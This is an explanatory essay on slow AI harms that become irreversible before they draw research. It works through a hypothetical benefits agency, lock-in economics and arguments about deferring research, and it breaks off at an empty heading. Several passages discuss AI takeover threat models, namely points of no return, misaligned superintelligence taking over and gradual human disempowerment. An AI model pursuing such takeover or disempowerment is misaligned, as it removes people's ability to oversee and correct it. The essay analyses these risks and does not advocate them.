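# Slow AI harms that become irreversible before researchers study them

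## What does it mean for a slow AI harm to be locked in before it is noticed?

A slow AI harm is damage that builds up over years through many ordinary uses of artificial intelligence (AI), rather than through a single event. For example, an office that hands its routine judgements to software may, over a decade, lose the people who could make those judgements. This can happen without an attack, and even if the software works roughly as its makers intended.

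Lock-in is a state so hard to leave that it persists even when most people would prefer another. A harm becomes salient when it gets enough attention to draw a sizeable research effort. Some researchers argue that studying slow AI harms can wait, because later researchers will be more numerous and have better tools. This deferral argument assumes that the harms will still be correctable when those researchers get to them, which is false for any harm that locks in before it becomes salient.

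Most writing on catastrophic risk from AI has concerned sudden events. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive view and contrasts it with an accumulative view, in which many smaller disruptions weaken political and economic institutions until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Slow AI harm is a broader category, since it does not have to end in collapse and most cases threaten nobody's survival. Kasirzadeh also observes that researchers usually distinguish existential risks from social ones by their scope and by whether society can recover. Slow harms do not fit this distinction well, because a modest harm within one public service can still be permanent.

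### A benefits agency over ten years

In a hypothetical case, a government agency pays housing and disability benefits. Several hundred caseworkers read the applications, phone claimants about missing papers, and decide each claim. In year 1, the agency hands this work to an AI system, which saves money and cuts decision times from weeks to minutes. No one notices that the system refuses too many people whose circumstances don't fit the application form, such as those with irregular earnings. Most of those refused never appeal.

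By year 4 the experienced caseworkers have retired or found other jobs, and the agency has not replaced them. By year 7 the legislature and the agency have written the eligibility rules around the system, with categories that only the system computes and deadlines that human caseworkers could not meet. In year 10 an auditor measures the harm for the first time by asking retired caseworkers to decide a sample of refused claims again, and finds that the agency should have paid a large share of them.

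| Year | What happens | What going back would take | Who knows of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: start | The AI system takes over casework and saves money | Ending the contract and keeping on staff who still know the work | Nobody |
| 4: lock-in begins | The experienced staff have left | Recruiting and training a new workforce over several years | Nobody, though some claimants suspect errors in their own cases |
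| 7: lock-in | The rules assume the system | A new workforce, new legislation and new procedures | Nobody, with the same exception |
| 10: visible damage, and the earliest date for salience | An auditor measures the wrongful refusals | The same as in year 7, with three more years of decisions to review | One auditor, and soon perhaps researchers and the press |

The damage itself runs from year 1. Only the evidence is new in year 10.

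### Lock-in and the cost of going back

Lock-in is a strong form of path dependence, the way early and sometimes accidental choices limit later ones. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, uses the term only when a past choice has made the alternatives effectively unavailable. It applies the term to infrastructure, supply chains, institutions and ways of thinking.

Taken literally, that definition would cover very few social arrangements, because a determined enough society can change almost any of them. It is more useful to treat lock-in as a matter of degree and measure it by reversal cost, which is the money, time and political effort needed to undo a change. Leaving the AI system would be hard for the benefits agency in year 4 and very hard in year 7. It would become impossible only under extreme conditions, for instance if no one anywhere could still do casework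 or teach it. Reversal cost doesn't include injuries already done. If a claimant lost a flat in year 2, nothing the agency decides in year 11 can give back the years in between.

Lock-in becomes harmful when something that is hard to change has a defect that nobody knew about while it was still easy to change. Lock-in is not a harm in itself. For example, hardly anyone minds that a country cannot easily change its railway gauge or mains voltage.

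David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described that predicament, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can still redirect it but knows too little about its effects to justify doing so. Once the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow", as quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). Collingridge used "control cost", a term close to reversal cost, for the expense of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision, and called a technology that resists redirection "entrenched". Genus and Stirling explain that he considered a technology forgiving of error when people can discover and remedy a mistake quickly and the mistake costs little in the end. The benefits agency does badly on that test, since discovery alone takes nine years.

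Many of Collingridge's cases were large, slow projects such as nuclear power, high-rise buildings, irrigation schemes and the space shuttle. Their long lead times and specialised infrastructure gave some warning that they would be hard to change. A casework system is quick to install and looks just as quick to remove, so an official who applied Collingridge's indicators of scale in year 1 might well have judged it safe.

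*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that experience since the 1970s refutes the starkest form of Collingridge's dilemma. Industrial democracies cleaned up their cars even after putting millions of dirty ones on the road, because the harm came from exhaust gases that engineers could measure and regulators knew how to limit. According to the article, even nuclear power, which Collingridge took as the clearest instance of the dilemma, has a good safety record. The risk was limited to a fairly small number of plants run by competent organisations, and people feared an accident enough to accept strict controls.

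These successes offer limited reassurance about slow AI harms. The same article's hard cases include technologies whose effects depend on how people and institutions respond to them, and technologies, AI among them, that are too loosely defined for anyone to say exactly what a rule should cover. Letting controls lag and then catch up, as happened with cars, counts as a success in the article only if the damage in the meantime causes no sudden collapse and nothing irreversible. Wrongful refusals also produce no pollutant that can be measured, and few people fear an efficient benefits office. The Collingridge dilemma is better read as a tendency than as a law, but the tendency is strong in the case of the benefits agency.

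### Noticed by whom?

Salience also comes in degrees. A few specialists may know of a problem for years before a research field takes it up. The public may hear of it even later, or before anyone else if there is a scandal. The auditor's report in year 10 alerts only a few people to the problem. For the deferral argument, the problem becomes salient only when enough people start working on it to have a fair chance of solving it.

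The 2023 forum essay *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)* sets a much higher bar for awareness. It defines a "Ram" as a point after which concern about extreme AI risks is so high "among the relevant audiences" that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable. Most slow harms will never need such measures, but it still matters which audience is aware of them. The essay considers national elites and the general population as separate possibilities. In the benefits agency's case, the people who could fund a study of wrongful refusals are mostly different from the people who could amend the statute, and either group may learn of the problem years before the other.

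Whether a harm was locked in before anyone noticed it therefore depends on the thresholds chosen for lock-in and salience, since both rise gradually. If lock-in begins with the rewritten rules in year 7 and the audit is enough for salience, the gap is three years. If lock-in begins with the loss of staff in year 4 and salience requires a research field, which forms in year 12, the gap is eight years. Under the strict definition, which requires the alternatives to be wholly out of reach, the agency is not in lock-in at all. Anyone who makes this claim about a real case needs to state which thresholds they are using.

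People may notice a harm before it is locked in but still too late to prevent the lock-in. After a problem becomes salient, researchers need years to produce a usable answer (research time), and governments or companies need more years to carry it out (enactment time). If the auditor had reported in year 5, two years before the new rules, a remedy that took three years to work out would still have arrived a year after them.

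### The point of no return

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo defines the point of no return as the day on which the people working to reduce AI risk "lose the ability to significantly reduce" it. He had career planning in mind. Someone who spends years acquiring credentials before starting on the problem should ask when it will be too late to have influence, which may be long before any AI holds political power.

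One of his three illustrations describes a superhuman AI that no one knows how to make safe, with rival developers close behind. In another, persuasion tools have wrecked public reasoning. In the third, which is closest to a slow harm, weak and narrow AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow down or to keep AI out of positions of power. Nothing dramatic has happened, but the people who now want a change wish they had built a political movement earlier, when there was less opposition.

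Commenters on the essay objected that no such day exists, because people lose influence gradually over years. One half-seriously traced the losses back to the ancient Greeks' failure to discover natural selection. The same commenter compared the problem to stopping a falling ball with a net. Whether it is too late depends on the strength of the net, so the ball's motion alone doesn't determine a point of no return. Kokotajlo had already conceded in the essay that control might fade over several years, and might already have begun to fade. He replied that he had always meant the point of no return to be relative to a particular group and the influence it still has.

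*AI Timelines and Points of No Return* describes a "soft" point of no return, at which people could in theory still switch the AI systems off but governments no longer have the will to do it. In a later discussion, one commenter asked how this could be a point of *no return*, given that political will comes and goes.

The objections refute the idea that lock-in happens on a single date, but not the more modest idea that a group with given means reaches a point after which it can do little. The director of the benefits agency probably passes that point around year 4, when rebuilding the workforce would cost more than any budget the director controls. The legislature has not passed it even in year 10. A scandal might restore political will overnight, which would make reversal easier, but the agency would still have to replace the caseworkers it lost.

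### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe what may be the largest slow harm. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials has reasons to keep them educated and reasonably content. As AI replaces people in these roles, those reasons weaken, and people also become less able to steer because their strikes, votes and purchases have less effect. Competition pushes companies and governments to replace people even if they would rather not, and losses of influence in one domain spread to others, as when firms spend their new wealth on lobbying. The result could be an "effectively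 irreversible" loss of human influence, even if no AI system ever seizes power.

A handful of specialists have already noticed gradual disempowerment, unlike the harm at the benefits agency, which nobody had noticed in year 7. But they cannot yet measure it. Kulveit and colleagues say it is still an open question where the thresholds lie beyond which human influence is critically compromised, so nobody can say how near such a threshold is, or whether some country or industry has crossed one.

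Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks this scenario underrates how much people would resist. In his reading, Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, includes feedback that makes matters worse but leaves out feedback that would slow the decline, so society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He expects interpretation, organised resistance and open conflict to alter the course. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer "not necessarily", because the companies that gain from replacing workers also gain the means to sway governments and public opinion.

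Jedlička is probably right that some opposition will come. But his list of neglected social mechanisms also includes path dependence and lock-in, and the harm is much harder to reverse if opposition begins after those have taken hold. If a local newspaper had collected a few dozen odd refusals in year 2, the agency could have put its caseworkers back on the files within weeks, because most of them would still have worked there.

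## When is it right to leave a slow threat to later researchers?

Leaving a problem to later researchers is often sensible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of drug discovery. If AI is about to make the search for new drugs much faster, a chemist who screens candidates by hand today makes a difference only until the faster method arrives, because its output will then far exceed the chemist's.

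The deferral argument applies the same reasoning to slow threats from AI. Different writers have supplied its parts, and not all of them would accept the whole. At its strongest it has four premises:

1. Later researchers will know more. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), an article for the Global Priorities Project, that people see distant threats poorly and aim their work better once a threat is close.
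2. Later researchers will be richer, and concrete problems will show themselves in time. The economist Robin Hanson makes this case in a blog post, *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, and in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019.
3. People can study a gradual threat as it unfolds and use powerful AI against it. The forum essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives this as a reason to postpone work on the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe.
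4. Aligned superintelligence, meaning AI that is far more capable than people and does what they want, will solve whatever is left. MacAskill and Moorhouse set out this position in order to dispute it.

If all four conditions hold, an hour of research on a slow threat will accomplish more in ten or twenty years than it does today. Researchers should then work on sudden threats, which may leave no second chance, or save their money.

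### Knowing more later

Ord calls the difficulty of judging distant threats "nearsightedness". Someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safe may discover that another risk was larger, that a different part of the AI problem was crucial, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation would have achieved more. In each case, part of the decade would have been wasted. Ord thought it "quite plausible" that specific research done now has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

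That figure is a guess, but a reasonable one for some slow harms. Someone who set out in 2014 to study how public agencies come to depend on AI would have had to guess what the systems could do, who would sell them, and which decisions officials would hand over.

The same article also gives reasons to start early. A change of direction does more good the sooner it happens. So does training, because people have longer to use what they learn. An hour spent recruiting others might lead to a hundred hours of their work later. Some research also has to be done in sequence, with each step finished before the next can start, though Ord was least sure how much weight this reason deserved.

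Ord concluded that people worried about existential risk should first choose directions and build capacity, and leave most research on specific risks to later decades. He made an exception for early research that helps establish whether a risk is credible. He also assumed there was plenty of time, citing a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040. His reasoning therefore supports postponing detailed remedies for slow harms, but not ignoring the harms themselves. The field that studies these harms hardly exists, so it needs the early work that Ord wanted done first.

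### Richer researchers and visible problems

In the AI Impacts interview, Hanson's general case for waiting was that people will know more about the problem later and that resources saved in the meantime will have grown. Anyone who wants to start early therefore has to show a special advantage in doing so, such as a choice that people can make only now.

Hanson imagined asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction or invasions of privacy by the police, to show how odd very early work can look. On this view, it makes sense to build a research field only shortly before someone needs it. Hanson added that engineers have usually controlled past systems by knowing in detail how they worked, and that nobody knows those details far in advance. He also warned that if the public hears many warnings before a problem is acute, it may have learned to ignore them by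 the time an acute problem arrives.

The analogy with the year 1000 depends on the threat being far in the future. Hanson thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, perhaps several. But slow AI harms can come from systems that offices already use. Researchers can examine those systems in the concrete detail Hanson asks for, so some of this work already meets his standard for when to begin.

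Hanson allows an exception for "foom", a scenario in which a single AI system suddenly becomes more powerful than everyone else. People could do little about it afterwards and nobody could predict the date, so they would have to prepare at once. Hanson accepts this reasoning but thinks foom is unlikely, and ends the blog post by asking why anyone who also rejects the scenario should treat AI risk as a priority now.

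Early lock-in is one possible reason not to leave a slow threat to later researchers. In the foom scenario, people have to act in advance because a sudden leap in AI capability will take away their influence before they can respond, but they can also lose it gradually. The harm at the benefits agency developed slowly, yet the only good time to act came before anyone had seen a reason to.

Hanson would probably reply that such cases are rare, because problems tend to become obvious. *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* gives the example of a taxi firm whose scheduling AI stops sending cars to waiting passengers. The firm would notice quickly and replace the system. More generally, Hanson expects competition to limit harm, for example when people can leave a bad employer or landlord for a better one.

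A taxi passenger left on the pavement knows that something has gone wrong and can call another firm. Claimants whom the benefits agency wrongly refuses often can't tell that the refusal was wrong, and they have no rival agency to try. Hanson's confidence is justified for products whose buyers feel the failures themselves, but much less so where the buyer saves money and somebody else bears the harm.

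In the blog post, Hanson also considers a worry closer to slow AI harm. Society may be stable only because of a fragile combination of habits, institutions and values, and AI might speed up the drift away from it. Hanson answers that people have said the same of immigration, genetic engineering and each new generation, so those who fear drift should try to slow change in general. That may be a fair complaint about singling out AI, but it doesn't help anyone decide when to start work, because changes caused by AI could still be hard to undo even if many other things cause drift too.

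### Watching a gradual threat unfold

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* contrasts gradual disempowerment with an AI takeover or a coup by people who control powerful AI. By the time either of those is apparent, it may be too late to respond, and whoever is behind it will fight back. Gradual disempowerment would leave time to observe it, and people would understand it far better once it had begun than they can now. Unless the AI systems were severely misaligned, people could also use them to respond. If literally everyone were losing influence, they would all have a very strong incentive to stop it.

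The essay suggests that while disempowerment is under way, millions of superintelligent systems, thinking more than a hundred times as fast as people, could spend years working out how to align AI properly.

Of the four premises, this one suits slow harms best, because it makes their slowness an advantage. But it assumes that people who live through a gradual change come to see it more clearly, and the essay describes how the opposite could happen. In its attempt at the strongest case for the disempowerment scenario, people adopt ideologies that justify what they are already doing. Most choose AI products that play down the long-term danger, and they hear warnings as attacks on their status. Officials and company owners are too numerous and too divided to agree on a response. According to the essay, this story is more convincing than expected, but still not very likely.

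A commenter on the essay doubted that truthful AI advisers would be enough, given how often political leaders today appoint or listen to bad ones. Incentives may not be enough either. In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, the more influence people lose, the more reason they have to reverse the change and the less able they are to do it.

In the comments, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that its dynamics are already at work, and pointed to the race between AI developers. The essayist doubted that the problem was worth much attention in advance but agreed that it would be worth attention while it was happening. Anyone who accepts both statements has no reason to wait. The remaining dispute is about whether the process has started, and people can only settle that by looking for it.

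### Leaving the rest to superintelligence

The argument for leaving every problem except alignment to superintelligence has two cases. If superintelligent AI is badly misaligned, it will take over, and no other preparation will have mattered. If it is aligned, people can ask it to solve their remaining problems. Either way, the argument goes, alignment is the only thing to work on now.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think nanotechnology and technology for shaping human preferences will probably come late, so most preparation for them can be left to later researchers. They give four reasons why other problems can't wait.

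Some challenges arise early. AI that damages public reasoning might arrive before any AI that could help to govern it. People might also use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country or a company. They would then control the superintelligence that came later, and nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power.

Some opportunities close early. Governments are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and those norms could affect how many drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and noted that the last significant one had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

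**Some remedies take years whatever the technology.** Countries need time to negotiate treaties and build institutions, people need time to learn, and politicians and chief executives usually hold their posts for years. Procedure takes time even in an emergency. MacAskill and Moorhouse recount that during the COVID-19 pandemic, the US drug regulator held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results were announced, possibly in part because a rule required 15 days' public notice.

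**Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will hold power.** The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of them. They could therefore agree in advance that whichever reached superintelligence first would share the benefits, but once one had won, it would have no reason to sign.

MacAskill and Moorhouse write about a period when AI squeezes a century of technical progress into a decade or less, which is much faster than most slow harms develop. But several of their reasons also apply to slower change. For example, before the benefits agency chose a supplier, every bidder might have accepted a rule that the winner must let outsiders check a sample of refusals, because none knew who would have to comply. Once the contract was signed, the winner would have had a strong interest in opposing that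 rule.

Alignment also might not remove slow threats. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, calls gradual disempowerment the baseline outcome even if developers align AI with its users, because people will keep handing AI more power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives a much lower estimate, putting the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment at about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

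Smaller slow harms don't depend on who is right about this. The benefits agency wanted to decide claims quickly and cheaply, and its system did that. A more capable system with the same instructions might have done the same harm faster.

Even someone who expects AI to solve most slow threats can do useful work beforehand. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest collecting good data, framing questions well, and removing the procurement rules and privacy obstacles that could keep governments from using advanced AI when they need it.

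### The timing condition

All four premises could be true and the deferral argument could still fail. They concern how capable later researchers will be, and a capable researcher who arrives after lock-in can do little. Deferral therefore depends on a further condition:

> date of salience + research time + enactment time must fall before the date of lock-in

Suppose a harm becomes salient in 2032 and irreversible in 2035. If researchers need 8 years to find a usable answer and governments need 6 more to carry it out, the remedy takes effect in 2046, 11 years too late. Even if AI made the research instantaneous, the remedy would take effect in 2038, still 3 years too late.

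The table varies this example. All the figures are invented.

| Variation | Work starts | Research | Enactment | Remedy takes effect | Lock-in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2032 | 8 years | 6 years | 2046 | 2035 | 11 years late |
| Instant research | 2032 | None | 6 years | 2038 | 2035 | 3 years late |
| Instant research, quick enactment | 2032 | None | 2 years | 2034 | 2035 | 1 year early |
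| Researchers start before the harm is salient | 2027 | 8 years | 6 years | 2041 | 2035 | 6 years late |
| Early start, with both stages halved | 2027 | 4 years | 3 years | 2034 | 2035 | 1 year early |
| A stopgap delays lock-in | 2032 | 8 years | 6 years | 2046 | 2047 | 1 year early |

In this example, an early start isn't enough by itself. The work takes 14 years, so finishing before 2035 would have meant starting before 2021. Starting in 2027 helps only if something else changes too, such as faster enactment or a later lock-in. A stopgap might be a rule that an agency must keep enough trained staff to run without its AI system. This wouldn't be a permanent solution, but it would give slower work time to finish.

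The condition also shows when deferral is right. The latest safe date to start is the date of lock-in minus the time needed for research and enactment. If that date is decades away, Ord and Hanson have the stronger argument, and researchers who begin today will probably waste effort. If it has already passed, waiting for the threat to attract attention means giving up on prevention.

Leaving a slow threat to later researchers can bring a remedy sooner if AI speeds up the relevant research enough. A project that would take 8 years from 2027 might take only 2 from 2032, and would then finish a year earlier despite the later start. But waiting brings the remedy forward only if each year of delay cuts more than a year from the combined time for research and enactment. If it cuts less, waiting can still save money, provided the remedy arrives before the harm becomes irreversible.

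The benefits agency case fails the condition even if research and enactment take no time, because the harm was locked in before it became salient. Only people who looked for the harm before it was salient could have prevented the lock-in.

The condition is too lenient in one way, because a remedy that takes effect the day before lock-in would meet it even if people had suffered the harm for years. It can also be too strict, because governments sometimes act before researchers have a good answer, so research and enactment may overlap.

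### When lock-in comes by degrees

Lock-in is a matter of degree. People can reverse a harm as long as they can muster enough money, skill, tools and political support to do it. Waiting improves their position only if these resources grow faster than the amount needed to reverse the harm.

Suppose that capacity starts at 100 and the effort needed to reverse the harm starts at 40, in the same arbitrary units. If capacity grows by 10% a year and the effort needed grows by 25%, capacity falls below the effort needed during the eighth year. If capacity grows by 30% a year instead, its lead widens. A researcher could wait safely for a few years in the first case, but would be in a weaker position each year. In the second case, waiting is a good idea.

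This is a problem for the plan to save money now and spend it later. Ord assumed that investments would earn a real return of a few per cent a year, enough to buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. Savings that double in 25 years can't keep up with a reversal cost that rises as fast as the benefits agency's did in its first few years. Deferral requires capacity to grow much faster, and AI is the obvious way that could happen. AI could also limit the reversal cost, for example by helping to train new caseworkers or finding every rule that depends on the old system.

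Capacity has several parts, however, and a surplus of one may not make up for a shortage of another. A government might have excellent research on how to rebuild its casework but no majority willing to fund the rebuilding. Under gradual disempowerment, political capacity could shrink while technical capacity grows.

A harm can also suddenly become much harder to reverse after years of little change, such as when the last experienced manager retires or a new statute takes effect. A researcher who extrapolated from those years would badly overestimate how long it was safe to wait.

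### Dividing effort between early and late lock-in

In practice, nobody knows when a harm will lock in. A researcher might think it will probably take 40 years but could happen within ten. Leaving it to later researchers would be right on the longer timeline and wrong on the shorter one, so the researcher has to decide how much effort each possibility deserves.

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) used a simple model of a similar choice to compare safety work for two cases: roughly human-level AI arriving within 20 years of the time of writing, and arriving in 20 to 70 years. The late case seemed much more likely, which seems to favor concentrating on it, but many more people would have time to work on it. Only people already alive and working could do anything about the early case.

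The model starts with the value of one extra unit of work on a problem, which is the probability of facing the problem multiplied by the chance that the extra unit solves it.

To estimate the second part, Cotton-Barratt assumes that nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten or a hundred. Going from 10 to 100 researcher-years of work then raises the chance of success about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The chance of success rises with the logarithm of total work, so the value of an extra researcher-year is inversely proportional to the total. An extra year is worth ten times as much on a problem that will receive 100 researcher-years as on one that will receive 1,000.

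Not all present work will turn out to be relevant, because of nearsightedness, so the model includes a factor for that too. Dividing the value of early-scenario work by the value of late-scenario work gives:

> value ratio = (probability of early ÷ probability of late) × (relevance of early work ÷ relevance of late work) × (total resources for late ÷ total resources for early)

The last ratio is inverted, unlike the others, because each extra unit of work helps less on a problem that receives more work in total.

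Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The last row of the table belongs to a second model.

| Ratio | Number of estimates | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to late | 8 | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of present work, early to late | 5 | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
| Total resources, late to early | 5 | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
| Work done so far, late to early | 5 | 1 to 10 | 3 |

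Multiplying the medians (0.22 × 1.5 × 10) gives about 3.3, so extra work on the early scenario was worth about three times as much as extra work on the late one, even though the early scenario was less than a quarter as likely.

This first model leaves out that work today may attract more work later, which was one of Ord's main reasons for building capacity. The second model goes to the other extreme and assumes that work on each problem grows exponentially until the solution is needed, and that anyone who raises the total so far by 1% also raises every later total by 1%. Because success depends on the logarithm of the total, that 1% is worth the same whenever the deadline comes. Apart from the probabilities, the value of extra work therefore depends only on how much work each problem has already received, since one extra unit is a larger share of a smaller total. The medians now give 0.22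 × 3, or about 0.66, so work on the late scenario is worth about 1.5 times as much as work on the early one.

Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models and concluded that neither kind of work was hundreds of times better than the other, and that there was a weak case for giving the early scenario more attention than it was getting. The estimates can't support a much stronger conclusion, because multiplying all the lowest figures in the first model gives about 0.12, while multiplying all the highest gives 153. A different assumption about diminishing returns could also change the results substantially.

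The paper adds a psychological reason to suspect that people neglect unlikely early scenarios. Someone who prepares for one will usually appear, in hindsight, to have wasted years. Few people want to take that risk with their careers, even when the preparation is a good bet.

The formula also applies to early and late lock-in. Suppose a researcher thinks that a harm is a quarter as likely to lock in early as late, that present work is equally relevant to both cases, and that the late case would receive eight times as much research. By this formula, work on early lock-in is twice as valuable as work on late lock-in (0.25 × 1 × 8 = 2).

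But a solution to a slow harm also has to take effect before lock-in, and the formula has no term for that. If a solution found now would have a 10% chance of taking effect in time in the early case and an 80% chance in the late case, the ratio falls from 2 to 0.25, making work on late lock-in four times as valuable as work on early lock-in. If early lock-in can't be prevented, work on preventing it has no value, however likely or neglected the early case may be. The model therefore supports early work most strongly where lock-in could come soon but can still be prevented.

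The comparison is imperfect in other ways too. Cotton-Barratt's model assumes that safety work doesn't affect when AI arrives, but people can delay lock-in, for example by keeping trained staff. Such work turns an early case into a late one, and neither model counts that as a benefit. The arrival of human-level AI is also a single event, whereas there are many slow harms, some of which may lock in soon and others never. A method for detecting wrongful refusals could help with several of them.

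The estimate of total resources is the most doubtful part of the comparison. Early work ranks higher in the first model on the assumption that many people will work on the late problem, but a slow harm that never becomes salient will not attract them. Early lock-in then loses its advantage in the formula. The case for deferral weakens even more, because there are no later researchers to leave the problem to.

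In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) modeled a related choice, in which a funder decides each year how much to save and how much to spend on safety research and on influence over AI developers. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do. In the model, influence can become more expensive as other groups compete for it. They found that the best plan was usually to spend between 5% and 35% of the fund each year, and estimated that funders were spending at most 3%.

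Cook and Corlouer also tested a case that bears on Hanson's advice to save until problems appear. They added a "fire alarm" to the model, a clear warning shortly before AGI arrives that lets the funder spend the remaining money in time. With a year's warning, the funder did 56% better by the model's measure of success than with none. Yet the best plan was to spend more before the alarm, not to save more for it. Cook and Corlouer stress that the inputs are their own guesses and that the model handles research by outsiders poorly, so the percentages deserve little trust. Still, the result is evidence against treating a reliable warning as a reason to save, and a slow harm may come with no such warning.

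### What economists say about irreversible choices

A well-known economic argument for waiting at first seems to support deferral. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a decision can't be undone and better information is coming, keeping the choice open has value in itself. They were considering the development of wild land, which a developer can still build on next year but nobody can easily restore after building. Comparing building now with never building leaves out the option of deciding later, so it makes building now look better than it is. This is called the irreversibility effect, and it holds even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

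Suppose the benefits agency can dismiss its caseworkers now or keep them for three years while it tests the AI system. Dismissing them now saves £10 million over the three years. There is a 70% chance that the system is sound and relying on it brings a further £100 million in later years, and a 30% chance that it is unsound and costs £150 million in later years. The expected value of dismissing the caseworkers now is £35 million (10 + 70 − 45), so this option looks worthwhile if considered alone. If the agency keeps them, learns whether the system is sound, and dismisses them only if it is, the expected value is £70 million.

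Arrow and Fisher's argument favours postponing the step that is hard to undo. For slow AI harms, that step is usually adopting AI in a way that removes the alternatives. If researchers postpone their work while adoption continues, it may become impossible to go back before anyone tries. The same argument can also count against regulation, if a restriction would be hard to repeal and would do lasting damage.

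The benefit of waiting also depends on learning something in the meantime. If the agency keeps its caseworkers for three years but nobody checks the refusals, it will know no more than it did at the start. It will then dismiss the caseworkers because the odds still look good, and the expected value will be 70 − 45, or £25 million. That is £10 million less than if it had dismissed them on the first day.

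## How can a change become irreversible while it still looks harmless?

The benefits agency took a series of ordinary steps to save money, and together they made its use of AI hard to reverse, though nobody had decided to make the system permanent. Economists and ecologists have modelled processes like this for decades, and in 2026 researchers published similar models of how people give up skills and knowledge when AI supplies the answers. These models can show that a harmless-looking change may become irreversible under certain assumptions, but not whether those assumptions hold in a real office or country, or whether a threshold is near.

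### Choices that reinforce one another

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur studied technologies that become more attractive as more people adopt them, an effect called increasing returns. Users find faults, engineers fix them, and more workers learn the system.

In Arthur's model, two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks whichever technology pays more at that moment. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. The payoff has two parts:

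> payoff = value of the technology to this adopter + (gain from each earlier adoption × number of earlier adoptions)

Adopters who prefer B will still choose A if A is far enough ahead:

> A's lead over B > strength of the preference for B ÷ gain from each earlier adoption

Once A's lead passes that limit, both kinds of adopter choose A, so the lead can only grow. The same holds for B.

Suppose local benefits offices are replacing their old software with one of two systems. System A decides claims by itself, while system B helps caseworkers decide them. An office gets 10 units of value from the system it prefers and 5 from the other, plus 2 units for every office already using the system it picks. Its preference is therefore worth 5 units, which a lead of more than 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5 offices outweighs. Once either system leads by three offices, it is locked in, because every later office gets more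 value from choosing it, even if that office prefers the other system.

| Office | Prefers | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Chooses | A's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 5 | A | 1 |
| 2 | B | 7 | 10 | B | 0 |
| 3 | A | 12 | 7 | A | 1 |
| 4 | A | 14 | 7 | A | 2 |
| 5 | B | 11 | 12 | B | 1 |
| 6 | A | 16 | 9 | A | 2 |
| 7 | A | 18 | 9 | A | 3: lock-in |
| 8 | B | 15 | 14 | A | 4 |
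| 9 | B | 17 | 14 | A | 5 |

Lock-in happens when the seventh office signs its contract. The contract looks ordinary because the office prefers A and gets it. Five offices now use A and two use B, which looks like healthy competition. The first visible sign of lock-in is the eighth office, which prefers B but takes A because so many others have. Even that office has little reason to complain, since it gets 15 units, more than any of the first five offices got when they chose.

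With these numbers, A and B start with equal odds, and chance decides which one wins. On average, one of them locks in after nine offices have chosen. If the first office happens to prefer A, A's chance of winning rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

Going back soon becomes expensive. When A leads by three, an office that prefers B would need a subsidy of just over 1 unit to choose it. The subsidy would have to exceed 15 units at a lead of 10, and 95 units at a lead of 50.

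The winner can also be the worse system. Suppose that each adoption of B added 3 units instead of 2. After 100 adoptions, B would give the next office at least 305 units, while A would give it at most 210 after the same number. A could still lock in once six offices had adopted it and two had adopted B, because the next office compares only what the systems offer at that point.

None of these payoffs includes effects on the claimants. If system A wrongly refuses thousands of people, every number in the table stays the same, because the offices don't bear the harm.

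Arthur's result depends on several simplifications, which an earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), sets out. In his model, adopters can't wait, and they keep what they choose. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price to win early customers. The gains from adoption never run out. If they level off, both technologies can survive. With diminishing returns, as when hydroelectric plants use up the best dam sites, the market tends towards an even split and early accidents have no lasting effect.

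Arthur thought the most common real case differed slightly from the model. People adopt a technology because it suits them, but by the time conditions change, workers and equipment have adapted to it. The working paper gives the example of FORTRAN, a programming language from the 1950s. This case fits slow AI harms better than a race between two newcomers, because the original choice may have been entirely reasonable.

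### Thresholds and delayed effects

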